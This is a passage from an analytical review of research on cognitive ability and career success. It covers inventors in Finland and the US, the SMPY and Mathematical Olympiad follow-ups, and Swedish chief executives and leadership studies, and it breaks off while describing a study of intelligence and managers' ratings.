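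The choice of test is a more serious problem, because completing patterns is closer to an engineer's work than to a lawyer's. When the researchers added the verbal and arithmetic tests for inventors, the coefficient for the top 5 percent on the visuospatial test fell from 3.5 points to 2.2, while a top-5-percent score added 1.5 points on the verbal test and 1.9 on the arithmetic test. They published no such breakdown for doctors and lawyers. In the data of Dal Bó and colleagues, both professions score well above average on the Swedish army's broader test, so the near-zero result for Finnish lawyers probably has more to do with the use of pattern puzzles than with intelligence.

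The outcomes aren't quite comparable either. A patent is something a person produced, while a medical or law degree shows only that he entered and finished a course of study by age 35. A successful treatment or a case won would be a fair counterpart to the patent. The study does show that visuospatial ability matters more for inventing than for qualifying in medicine or law, but it is much weaker evidence that the same is true of general intelligence.

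### Brothers, fathers and degrees

Clever men might invent more because they grew up in families that encouraged both good test scores and tinkering. To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared 82,054 brothers born no more than three years apart, which removes the influence of anything the brothers shared, such as their parents' wealth and parenting. The coefficient for the top 5 percent fell only slightly, from 3.5 points in an ordinary regression on these men to 3.2 between brothers. Among brothers born within a year of each other, it was 2.7 with both methods.

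The effect disappeared among brothers born in the same year, nearly all of whom must be twins. But this sample had only 4,117 men, and at the overall rate about 55 of them would be inventors. The estimate is −0.3 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is compatible with a true effect of 2 points. The larger samples deserve more weight, but even there, differences between brothers, such as an illness or an early love of puzzles, could affect both the score and the career.

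Ability and a rich father also seemed to reinforce each other. Having a father in the top 5 percent for income raised the chance of inventing by 0.6 points for most men, but by 2.1 points for men in the top 5 percent for ability. The researchers concluded that Finland was wasting talent, since some very able men would have invented more if they had come from better-off families. This is plausible, but the result is less solid than the main one. It was only weakly significant among brothers, and it lost significance when the model allowed for able men gaining more from an advanced technical degree.

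Ability leads to patents mainly through education. About 60 percent of the inventors had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field, compared with 6 percent of other men. Adding a man's own education to the model raises the share of variation it explains from 1.7 to 7.7 percent and cuts the coefficient for the top 5 percent in ability from 3.5 points to 1.6. A technical master's degree adds 10 points and a technical doctorate 22. More than half of the effect of ability therefore comes from schooling, or at least from whatever leads able men to take technical degrees.

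The published version, *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), has a larger sample of 1.45 million people, including women, and a different emphasis. It omits the comparison with doctors and lawyers from its main text, so that comparison rests on the 2017 working paper. It still reports the main finding on ability, in a subsample of 421,729 men, and adds that the curve was even steeper for overall IQ than for the visuospatial test.

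The new article is mostly about whether having educated parents makes children more likely to become inventors. To separate the effect of a degree from the other advantages of people who get degrees, Aghion and colleagues used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when that parent was 19. Finland opened several universities in this period, so some parents got a degree largely because a university had opened nearby. In families like these, having at least one parent with a master's degree raised a son's chance of inventing by 4.6 percentage points, or by 2.9 points when the model included his test score. The researchers found no sign with this method that the most able sons gained more than others from educated parents. This makes the general idea that talent needs a privileged home less convincing, though it doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerned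 fathers' income.

### Childhood maths scores in the United States

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. The study measured ability by the school test scores of 2.5 million children in New York City. Maths scores in third grade (age eight or nine) strongly predicted who would later hold a patent, and English scores did not improve the prediction once maths scores were known. In the Finnish study the verbal test did improve it, but both studies suggest that invention draws more on quantitative and spatial skills than on verbal ones.

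The American study is better known for its findings on opportunity. Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Third-grade maths scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from high-income and low-income families, and almost none of the gap between boys and girls. Eighth-grade scores explained half of the income gap, so poorer children had fallen behind between the two grades. The NBER Digest (2018) reports an estimate that differences in ability at birth explain only 5.7 percent of the demographic gap. This must be an extrapolation, because maths ability can't be tested at birth.

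These results are compatible with the Finnish ones, in which ability was the best predictor, because the two studies answer different questions. Bell and colleagues asked why rich children invent more than poor ones, and Aghion's group asked which characteristics distinguish inventors from other men. Ability can matter a great deal for individuals and still explain little of the gap between rich and poor, because many poor families have able children. In the Finnish data too, adding the son's test score to a model that already includes his parents' status and education lowers the coefficient for a top-earning father by only about a fifth.

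LSE Business Review's *Exposure to innovation influences who becomes an inventor* (2018) says that the best maths pupils are much more likely to become inventors only if their families have high incomes. The paper makes a weaker claim, that able children from poorer families are much less likely to become inventors than equally able children from rich families. This allows for ability having some effect among poorer children.

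Bell's group thinks the missing factor is contact with inventors. Children whose parents held a patent in amplifiers were much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas, and it is hard to imagine a gene or a general school subject having this effect. Moving a child from an area with few inventors, such as New Orleans, to one with many, such as Austin, would raise the chance of inventing by between 17 and 50 percent. This effect is modest compared with the sixfold difference between top and middling scorers in Finland.

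The Finnish estimates fit this account: a father's technical training adds 0.9 points to his son's chance of inventing and takes 0.6 points off his chance of a law degree. Some of the apparent difference in how much careers reward intelligence may come from families steering equally able sons towards different careers.

### What a patent measures

Bell and colleagues concede that many innovations are never patented and that many patents are not meaningful innovations. European law also excludes scientific theories, mathematical methods and ways of doing business from patents, so a physicist's or a manager's best idea may be missing from these data. The average Finnish patent names two inventors, and the longest list has 14. Each inventor on a patent counts equally, however much they contributed.

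Citations are a partial measure of a patent's importance, because later patents cite important ones more often. Bell's group notes that citations correlate well with companies' profits and market values. The Finnish researchers defined a star inventor as someone with a patent cited at least five times in its first five years. Being in the top 5 percent for ability raised the chance of becoming a star inventor by about three times the average rate, compared with 2.6 times for becoming an inventor at all. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to think that ability only helps people produce trivial patents.

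Some of the Finnish men counted as non-inventors will become inventors later. The youngest were about 28 when the data ended, and in the United States the most cited patents usually come when inventors are in their mid-forties. Men who moved abroad before their first invention are missing too, because the data include only patents with a Finnish address. If emigrants and late starters are more able than average, the true link between ability and invention is somewhat stronger than the measured one.

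Whether someone has a patent also depends on their job. An engineer in a company laboratory has colleagues, equipment and a legal department that files applications, while an equally clever schoolteacher has none of these. Even an engineer with many patents may have no say in how they are used, because under Finnish law an employer may take over an employee's invention if it falls within the company's line of business, in return for reasonable compensation.

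## Differences in ability among the very able

The Finnish data can't show whether the chance of becoming an inventor keeps rising beyond an IQ of about 125. Many people accept the threshold hypothesis, which holds that a scientist has to be clever enough for the work, but that beyond that point drive, originality and luck decide who succeeds. In 2005, 79 academic administrators and researchers claimed in a letter to *Science* that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers. If they were right, technical work would require high ability, but exceptional ability would bring no further advantage.

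### Giving children an exam for older students

The main evidence against the threshold hypothesis comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its later directors, Lubinski and Benbow, describe the method in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006). Children in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT college admissions exam at 12 or 13, four or five years early. Such children all get nearly everything right on school tests, but their SAT scores spread out as widely as those of high school students. Few had learned any algebra, so the directors think the exam measured their reasoning more than their schooling.

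The study follows more than 5,000 people in five groups, and the researchers plan to survey the talent-search groups until the age of 65.

| Group | People | Recruited | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | Top 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | Top 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | Top 3 in 100 on a school test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | Graduate students in leading science, maths and engineering departments |

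Children could enter the first three groups with a high score in either maths or verbal reasoning, so some of them are gifted mainly in verbal reasoning, despite the study's name.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a later review, sets out what a fair test of the threshold hypothesis needs. The ability test must be hard enough to separate the able from the exceptional, the sample must be large, there must be several measures of rare success, and careers must have had time to develop. The review also stresses that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent, since recorded IQs go beyond 200. That figure exaggerates how much people in the top 1 percent usually differ. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would reach 200, and the average IQ would be about 136 in the lowest quarter of the top 1 percent and about 147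 in the highest quarter.

### Patents and publications within the top 1 percent

The 2021 review ranks more than 2,300 participants by their combined SAT scores at age 13 and compares what the top and bottom quarters had achieved more than 25 years later. The top quarter did better on every measure. The ratios were 3.56 for a doctorate, 3.01 for a patent, 4.55 to 4.97 for literary or scholarly publications and 2.31 for an income in the top 5 percent, according to RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells intelligence tests.

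These figures are odds ratios, though RIOT IQ describes them as how many times more likely the top quarter was to succeed. An odds ratio is larger than the ratio of chances when an outcome is common. For example, if 20 percent of the bottom quarter had doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47 percent of the top quarter had them, a little over twice as many.

The gap in patents is still bigger than the bell-curve model would imply. The correlation of 0.3 that fits the Finnish inventors would give an odds ratio of about 1.6 between groups 11 IQ points apart. The measured ratio is nearly twice that, but it is imprecise because each quarter had fewer than 600 people and few patents.

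Differences in education do not fully explain why high scorers produce more. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, divided 1,586 people from the top 1 percent by their highest degree. Within each group (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication as adults. According to the 2021 review, the pattern also holds after controlling for the calibre of the university. Aghion and colleagues likewise found in the Finnish data that ability still raised the chance of inventing after they allowed for education.

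Controlling for degrees doesn't remove every other influence, though. Stanley's team provided courses and advice as well as doing research, and a child who scored 700 probably got more attention than one who scored 450. Some of the later difference may come from that attention. Another concern is that so much of the evidence comes from one team. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified", and Benbow is an author of all five.

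### The top one in 10,000

SMPY's third group consists of children who scored at least 700 in maths or 630 in verbal reasoning, out of 800, before they turned 13. Duke University ran its own talent search, so researchers from the two programmes could repeat the study on 259 Duke students who met the same standard. The Duke students did somewhat less well than the SMPY group on most measures but far better than the general population, in which about 2 percent of people have a doctorate and 1 percent a patent. Vanderbilt University, where SMPY is now based, called the result a strong validation.

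| By about age 40 | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

These figures allow a rough check on whether the curve flattens. If the chance of a patent stopped rising at the level of the average man in the Finnish top 5 percent, about 4 percent of people in these two groups would have one. If it kept rising as the model with a correlation of 0.3 predicts, about 12 percent would. The researchers found 15 and 9 percent, and 12 is midway between them. Both predictions are probably a little low, because most of the SMPY children were boys and men hold most patents. Even so, the data fit a continuing rise much better than a plateau.

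A few people account for much of what the group produced. According to Vanderbilt's *Who Rises to the Top?*, seven of SMPY's 320 people won more than 77 percent of the research grant money, and three wrote nearly 44 percent of the software. The group's averages are therefore a poor guide to any one person's career.

*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people from the same SMPY group with 586 former graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments, when both groups were in their mid-thirties. Similar shares of each group had tenured or tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities, so a single exam at 12 predicted academic success about as well as admission to an elite science department. More of the former graduate students, who had already committed themselves to science, had patents (26.6 percent,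 compared with 14.5 percent of the SMPY group and 19.0 percent of its members who had qualified in maths).

About 52 percent of the SMPY group had doctorates in this survey, compared with 44 percent in the count at age 38. The share shouldn't fall as the group gets older, so either one sample was unrepresentative or the later count was incomplete. Small differences between these percentages therefore probably don't mean much.

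### Science, law and business in the same group

SMPY also allows a comparison between technical and other careers. The figures below, from the 2006 review, cover the qualifications that men had earned by age 33. The most able group includes only people who scored at least 700 in maths, and it had too few women for a useful comparison.

| Men's qualifications | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
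|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in maths, computing, engineering or physical science | 5.6% | 13.1% | 28.0% |
| Medical degree | 9.9% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Law degree | 7.9% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Master's in business | 12.4% | 9.1% | 6.5% |

The share of men with a technical doctorate rises fivefold from the least to the most able group. The shares with medical and law degrees hardly change, and the share with a business degree falls by about half. This comparison resembles the Finnish one of inventors, doctors and lawyers and has the same weakness, because the most able group was selected on maths scores and people tend to study what they are best at. The few who chose business still seem to have been very good at it. Of the 20 men and women in Lubinski and colleagues' survey who had an MBA, 19 got it from a top-ten American business school, and the other studied in Europe.

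In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 people from the first two groups about four decades after they took the SAT. Of these, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at Fortune 500 or other well-known companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organisations. Together, the participants had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents.

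Comparing the 4.1 percent directly with the 2.3 percent would be misleading, because one position is more selective than the other. If 200,000 Americans are top executives of this kind, which seems a generous estimate, that is about one worker in 800, and 2.3 percent is about 18 times the rate among all workers. Some of that difference must come from the families and schools of children who enter talent searches, but childhood talent for maths clearly doesn't keep people out of senior management.

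A more useful comparison would show whether the highest scorers within the group were also the most likely to become executives, but the closest available measure is income. The odds ratio between the top and bottom quarters is 2.31 for income, compared with 3.01 for patents and over 4.5 for publications. High incomes are more common than patents, but that explains little of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5, the bell-curve model gives an odds ratio of 2.0 for something that 5 percent of people achieve and 2.2 for something that 1 percent achieve. So exceptional ability may well raise the odds of publishing more than the odds of earning a high income. However, the researchers measured income in people's mid-thirties, when many future executives have not yet reached senior positions.

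### Spatial ability and interests

*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Ferriman-Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) concludes that among the very able, the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. Among the top 1 in 10,000, people who were much better at maths than at verbal reasoning reported 16 accomplishments in science and technology and 5 in the humanities and arts. People with the opposite pattern reported 7 and 13, respectively.

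The SAT doesn't test spatial ability, but 563 of the participants took separate spatial tests as teenagers. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. *Creativity and technical innovation* (Kell, Lubinski and colleagues, 2013) found that maths and verbal scores explained 10.8 percent of the variation in which kind of work they had produced. Adding spatial scores raised the total to about 18 percent. People with patents were usually stronger spatially than verbally, people who published in the humanities and social sciences were usually stronger verbally than spatially, and people who published in science and engineering tended to be strong in all three abilities. Since the analysis covers only people who had produced something, it doesn't show whether spatial ability makes people produce more.

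A test that leaves out a relevant ability will overlook some talented people. Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which began around 1920, used a largely verbal IQ test. Two boys who were tested and rejected, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

Interests matter too, and ability tests measure them badly. In another SMPY analysis, which covered 432 people, SAT scores explained 10 percent of the variation in whether they took degrees in the humanities, maths and science, or another field. A questionnaire about their values at age 13 explained a further 13 percent.

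### The mathematics Olympiad

Another team found similar results using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), to which each country sends up to six high school students a year. Contestants can score up to 42 points on six problems. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.3 to 4.5 percent more citations, depending on how the model controls for country. The participants' scores had an SD of 11 points, so a difference of one SD implies about a third more publications and 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ability stopped mattering above some threshold.

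Only 22 percent of the participants had a doctorate in maths, and presumably most of the others never published in the field, so these percentages combine two effects. According to Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), in *Invisible geniuses*, an earlier summary of the research, high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, and those who did were also more productive. They also found that people who just missed a medal did as well later as people who just won one, so the medal itself seems not to have helped their careers.

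IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from ten leading departments. Only about nine of the 4,710 participants had won one, so the ratio is imprecise, but the advantage is too large to be due to chance. Two of the four Fields medallists of 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had also won IMO gold (IMO, 2026). The other two had never competed in the IMO.

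### Olympiads in other subjects

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the research to the Olympiads in physics, chemistry, biology and informatics (programming). It looked for Olympiad participants among the winners of 126 major science prizes from 2010 to 2023. About one IMO gold medallist in 56 had won such a prize, compared with one graduate in 862 at Caltech, which had the highest rate of the ten leading universities in the comparison.

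Medals in the other contests predicted major prizes much less well than IMO medals did. IMO medallists (gold, silver and bronze combined) were about 30 times as likely to win a major prize as graduates of the ten universities, and informatics medallists were about 10 times as likely. Physics medallists had at most a small advantage, and chemistry and biology medallists had no detectable advantage.

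The results for chemistry and biology are weaker evidence than they seem. Only about one graduate in 4,100 from the ten universities wins a major prize, so even a few thousand medallists with the same chance would produce one winner at most. Given the margins of error, chemistry and biology medallists could be about three times as likely to win as the graduates, but not close to 30 times. The biology Olympiad also began only in 1990, so its first contestants were in their early fifties at most when the prize data ended.

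Agarwal and colleagues considered whether success in the experimental sciences depends more on equipment and luck. This can't be the whole explanation, because IMO participants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the informatics participants (10) or the physics participants (9) won in all fields. The IMO is the oldest of the contests, needs only pen and paper and draws on more students, so its medals may be harder to win. Its problems may instead call for a kind of reasoning that is useful in many sciences. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation is right. Until someone can, results for mathematicians are a poor basis for predictions about chemists, let alone about technical work in general.

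### Why citations barely follow scientists' test scores

Older studies of working scientists seem to support the threshold hypothesis. In 1966 Alan Bayer and John Folger compared biochemists' IQ scores with how often other researchers cited their work, and found almost no correlation. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole later reported a similar result for scientists in several fields. Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe gave unusually difficult tests to eminent American scientists. Their scores were very high on average but varied widely.

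Range restriction is part of the explanation, and it can lower the correlation here by more than the usual formula implies. Suppose that doctorates go to the 2 percent of people with the highest total of ability and drive, counted equally, and that later citations correlate with this total at 0.5. Ability and citations would then correlate at 0.35 in the whole population but at only 0.06 among people with doctorates, even though ability contributes as much to their work as to anyone else's. The less able scientists in this group got there by being unusually driven, and their drive also earns them citations. The standard formula would give a correlation of 0.27, because the SD of ability in the group is still about three-quarters of the population's.

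Easy tests can also hide differences among very able people. By the time SMPY's participants reached high school, both the top and the bottom quarter were close to the highest possible SAT score, so a study that used those later scores would have missed most of the difference between them. A school IQ test also seems to have been too easy for the physicist Richard Feynman, whose reported score of about 125 made him a popular example of genius without an exceptional IQ. Hsu (2008) points out that Feynman took the Putnam, a university maths contest, at short notice and got the top score in the country. Hsu guesses that Feynman would have scored over 190 in maths on Roe's test, but nobody can check this.

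Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a study of 200 scientists finds a correlation of zero, the true correlation among such scientists could still be as high as about 0.14, and the correlation in the general population could be higher.

These problems mean the old results can't establish a threshold, but they don't prove that ability strongly affects citations either. SMPY mostly counted people with at least one patent or publication, which is much easier to achieve than being widely cited. Citations also depend on the size of a field and the quality of a laboratory. Swedish data on top earners suggest that the benefits of ability may level off for some other kinds of success. In mathematics and invention, though, the studies that used hard enough tests found that the benefits continue well into the top 1 percent.

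### The same score in different circumstances

Practice improves both Olympiad scores and SAT scores at age 12, so neither is a pure measure of intelligence. Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate talent from training, but they show how much circumstances matter for people with equal scores.

Participants from low-income countries produced about 29 percent fewer mathematics publications and received about 43 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same IMO score. The reported figures, 34 and 56 percent, treat differences in logarithms as percentages. The disadvantage is equivalent to scoring about 12 points lower in the contest, which is more than the standard deviation of participants' scores.

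Much of the gap arises early. About 26 percent of participants from rich countries earned a doctorate in maths, and participants from low-income countries with the same score were 15 percentage points less likely to do so. Medallists from low-income countries were not significantly more likely to work in other academic fields or in industry, at least in jobs the researchers could find online. Agarwal and Gaule suspect that weak universities and a shortage of money at home are partly to blame. They also accept that contestants from poorer countries may train harder for the IMO, or may care less about mathematics itself than about getting into university. Either would make the same score mean something different in the two groups.

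Equally able men and women also had different careers. In Lubinski and colleagues' survey of the top-1-in-10,000 group, 52 percent of the men and 54 percent of the women had doctorates, but 17.8 percent of the men had patents, compared with 4.3 percent of the women. Among those who had qualified in maths, 20.1 percent of the men and 9.1 percent of the women had patents. Lubinski and Benbow emphasise differences in interests, and SMPY's gifted women did choose medicine and the life sciences more often than its gifted men. Bell and colleagues' work on American inventors suggests that contact with inventors in childhood matters too.

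## Managers and company leaders

The Swedish army gave the same test to future engineers and future company directors, so researchers can compare the two groups directly. Adams and colleagues did this with 1.3 million men born from 1951 to 1978. About 26,000 of them were chief executive of a company with at least five employees at some point between 2004 and 2010. Most of these companies were small, and only 148 men ran a large one, which the researchers defined as having assets of more than 10 billion kronor ($1.3 billion).

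The median head of a large company scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability and higher than 92 percent in noncognitive ability, which an army psychologist rated in an interview.

### Chief executives and engineers

The table converts the study's averages to the IQ scale and to standard deviations above the mean. The last two columns show the bell-curve model's estimates of how strongly each ability would have to correlate with success to produce these averages, given how rare the position is.

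| | Men | Average IQ | Noncognitive ability | Implied correlation, cognitive | Implied correlation, noncognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 9,384 | 118 | +0.74 SD | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Heads of large companies | 148 | 116 | +1.30 SD | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 115 | +0.46 SD | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 112 | +0.60 SD | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 109 | +0.64 SD | 0.22 | 0.23 |
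| All chief executives | 26,023 | 108 | +0.66 SD | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The average IQs of engineers and heads of large companies differ by less than half a point before rounding, well within the margin of error for 148 men. But there are 267 engineers for every head of a large company, and if cognitive ability mattered equally for both, the rarer position would have a much higher average. So cognitive ability seems to matter more for becoming an engineer (0.45) than for becoming the head of a large company (0.27), and noncognitive ability seems to matter less. Some of the younger men will have taken over large companies after 2010, but tripling the number of heads of large companies would raise the 0.27 only to 0.29.

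This comparison is somewhat unfair to company heads. Every engineer in the study has a degree, so the occupation selects for doing well at school, and engineers aren't the most successful 3 percent of men in any one career hierarchy. It would be fairer to compare the heads of large companies with leading engineers. Adams and colleagues come close to this by picking out engineers who earned about as much as the heads of large companies. These engineers differed from engineers in general much more in noncognitive ability than in IQ. Their average IQ was about 117, only two points higher, while their noncognitive ability was 1.05 SD above the mean, which is 0.59 SD higher than that of engineers in general. The study doesn't report these men's duties, and some of them probably managed other engineers.

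Heads of large companies and engineers have the same average score overall, but the company heads score 0.30 SD higher on the verbal part of the test and 0.39 SD lower on the technical part, which the army designed with mechanical jobs in mind. Without the technical part, the company heads would be slightly ahead. Chief executives of large companies also differ from those of small ones more in their average verbal score, which is 0.70 SD higher, than in their average technical score, which is 0.26 SD higher.

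### Getting the top job

To find out which traits lead to a chief executive's job, Adams and colleagues fitted an equation to the whole population:

chance of being a chief executive = constant + 0.59 × noncognitive ability + 0.31 × cognitive ability + 0.12 × height

Each trait is measured in standard deviations (SDs), the coefficients are in percentage points, and the equation also controls for the year of the data and the year of enlistment. The average chance is 1.1 percent, so one extra SD of noncognitive ability raises it by about half. Noncognitive ability has 58 percent of the total weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. (The coefficients give 30 percent for cognitive ability, which would make the shares add up to 100.) By this measure, a centimetre of height counts about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

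These weights mostly describe small companies, which make up 84 percent of the sample. For large companies, the study's appendix shows how many of the 148 men received each of the army's marks from 1 to 9, so one can calculate the chance of reaching the job at each mark. About one man in 2,100 with the top cognitive mark headed a large company, compared with one in 26,000 with the middle mark. This twelvefold advantage is more than twice the one the highest-scoring Finnish men had in becoming inventors. Most of the difference arises because heading a large company is rarer. The bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.27 would produce a ratio of about ten for a position this rare. The gap is wider still for noncognitive ability, at one in 690 with the top mark and one in 33,000 with the middle mark. However, fewer men get the top noncognitive mark than the top cognitive one, and each of these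 rates is based on between 9 and 33 men.

There may also be a rough minimum score. About 35 percent of Swedish men received one of the four lowest cognitive marks, and the model predicts about ten of them among the 148, but there was only one. Education probably explains much of this shortfall, because 86 percent of the heads of large companies had a degree, compared with 26 percent of all men. The model also predicts about 36 men with the top mark, but there were 25, so extra ability seems to help somewhat less at the top than the model assumes.

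Good scores on all three traits are far from enough to become the head of a large company. When the traits are combined using the weights above, the median head of a large company is in the top 5 percent of men, which leaves more than 60,000 men with a better combination. Adams and colleagues doubt that a preference for being doctors or professors explains much of this, because about 18,000 of these men worked in company management, 3,610 of them as chief executives of smaller companies. They suggest that experience, connections and luck determine who gets to the top.

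### Pay, company size and profits

A trait that helps people get a job doesn't necessarily help them do it well. The Swedish study measures how well chief executives do in the job by their pay, the size of their company and its financial results.

Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as other men. Holding the three traits constant reduces this to 9.7 times, so the traits explain about a tenth of the premium on the logarithmic scale that the researchers use. They explain 29 percent of engineers' much smaller premium. Ability could still matter in running a large company. Economists who study executive pay point out that a slightly better decision at a very large company can be worth a fortune, so a small advantage in talent could justify a large difference in pay. But if such talent explains the pay, the army's tests didn't measure most of it.

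Cognitive ability predicts chief executives' pay at least as well as noncognitive ability does. One extra standard deviation of cognitive ability goes with 13 percent more pay, compared with 11 percent for noncognitive ability and 5 percent for height. About half of this arises because abler men run larger companies. Controlling for education cuts the effect of cognitive ability to 3 percent, slightly below that of noncognitive ability (4 percent).

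Adams and colleagues report that the traits explain only 9 percent of the variation in pay and 7 percent of the variation in company size. These figures include more than 2 percentage points from controls for the years of the data and of enlistment. Range restriction weakens the correlations.

Chief executives' pay continued to rise roughly in line with cognitive ability, even among the highest scorers. The researchers found this when they split the top cognitive mark into four groups, each containing about 1 percent of the population.

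To study financial results, they followed 1,683 chief executives who had moved between companies and looked for differences between them that persisted from one company to the next. More intelligent executives borrowed more and made more acquisitions. Their companies earned slightly lower returns on assets, by 0.8 percentage points per SD of ability, but this result was barely significant and weakened when the researchers required longer records. Companies in trouble may also try harder to hire able people, which could explain the lower returns. The study gives no evidence that intelligence raises profits, but profits depend on so much besides the chief executive that a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

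### Founders

In the Swedish data, founders who ran their own family firm scored about 4 IQ points below the chief executives of nonfamily companies. (The paper's text gives the gap as half an SD, but its tables show half a point on the army's nine-point scale, or 0.27 SD.) The gap shrinks to 3.4 points among companies of the same size, and to 1.7 among companies of the same size and industry. The gap in noncognitive ability is smaller. Heirs who took over a family firm scored about the same as founders or slightly lower.

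These results are a poor guide to the founders of technology companies. In the study, a business counts as a family firm only if at least two relatives are owners or directors. Someone who started a software company with outside investors and no relatives on the board would be in the nonfamily group, along with the hired executives. The founder-run firms in the study were also small, with average assets of about $5 million.

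### American chief executives

Business leaders appear much more intelligent in American research than in Swedish research. Wai (2013) examined 2,254 members of the American elite, including billionaires and the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest by revenue. According to Private Wealth, a magazine for financial advisers, about 39 percent of the executives and 45 percent of the billionaires had attended a college or graduate school whose admission scores probably put them in the top 1 percent for ability. In Sweden, only 17 percent of the heads of large companies were in the top 4 percent.

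Part of the explanation is that Wai had no test scores for the individuals. He told Private Wealth that he would have preferred individual scores but considered each school's average a valid measure. But students at the same school differ, and if a school's average is right at the cutoff for the top 1 percent, about half of its students are below it. If all the schools were like this, the executives' 39 percent would fall to about 20 percent, plus any executives in the top 1 percent who had not attended such a school. A famous university also provides contacts and a reputation that help in business, so its graduates would be overrepresented among chief executives even if intelligence made no difference.

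The American positions are also more selective. About one American man of working age in 200,000 runs a Fortune 500 company, compared with one in 8,600 for the large companies in the Swedish study. If the implied correlation of 0.27 also held in the United States, the bell-curve model would predict an average IQ of about 119 for Fortune 500 chief executives, with about 13 percent of them in the top 1 percent. That is well below 39 percent but closer to 20 percent. Differences in method and selectivity could therefore account for most of the gap between the two countries.

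A later study by Wai and Heiner Rindermann estimated that people in the top 1 percent were 37 to 41 times as common among Fortune 500 chief executives as in the population. Executives with more education and ability ran companies with higher revenue, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015). This agrees with the Swedish finding on company size, though the reason may be that large companies prefer graduates of well-known universities. The chief executives did not rank highest among the American elites in the study.

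### What colleagues think of intelligent leaders

Psychologists have mostly studied leaders further down the hierarchy. In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. These figures are similar to recent estimates for job performance in general, and lower than researchers had believed. They combine studies of who emerges as the leader of a group with studies of who leads well, so they don't show whether intelligence matters more for becoming a leader or for leading well.

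Appearing intelligent predicted leadership better than scoring well on a test did. People may choose leaders who seem clever because cleverness is part of their idea of a leader, or they may assume that someone they already regard as a good leader is intelligent. Either way, test scores underestimate how much a reputation for intelligence helps. Judge and colleagues also found that intelligence correlated equally well with objective measures of leadership and with other people's perceptions of it. So for leadership, replacing ratings with objective measures doesn't seem to produce the large increase in the correlation that hands-on tests produced for other work.

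A weak average correlation could also hide a curve, with intelligence helping leaders up to a point and then harming them. Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of this kind in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to about one SD more intelligent than they are, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. The leader's influence then depends on the share of the group who are less intelligent but can still follow, minus the share who are more intelligent. If a is the leader's ability in SDs above the group's average, and Φ(a) is the share of a bell curve below a, then

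influence = [Φ(a) − Φ(a − 1)] − [1 − Φ(a)]

This is highest when a = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 SD above the group's average. The exact limit on what people can follow has little effect on the best level. If they could follow a leader two SDs above them, the best level would rise only to about 1.35 SD.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. The managers took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test. About eight people, mostly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss, rated each manager anonymously. The companies chose the raters so that managers couldn't pick their friends. The researchers predicted the ratings from intelligence and intelligence squared, controlling for personality, age, sex, company, country and year. A negative coefficient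 on the squared term means the curve bends downward.

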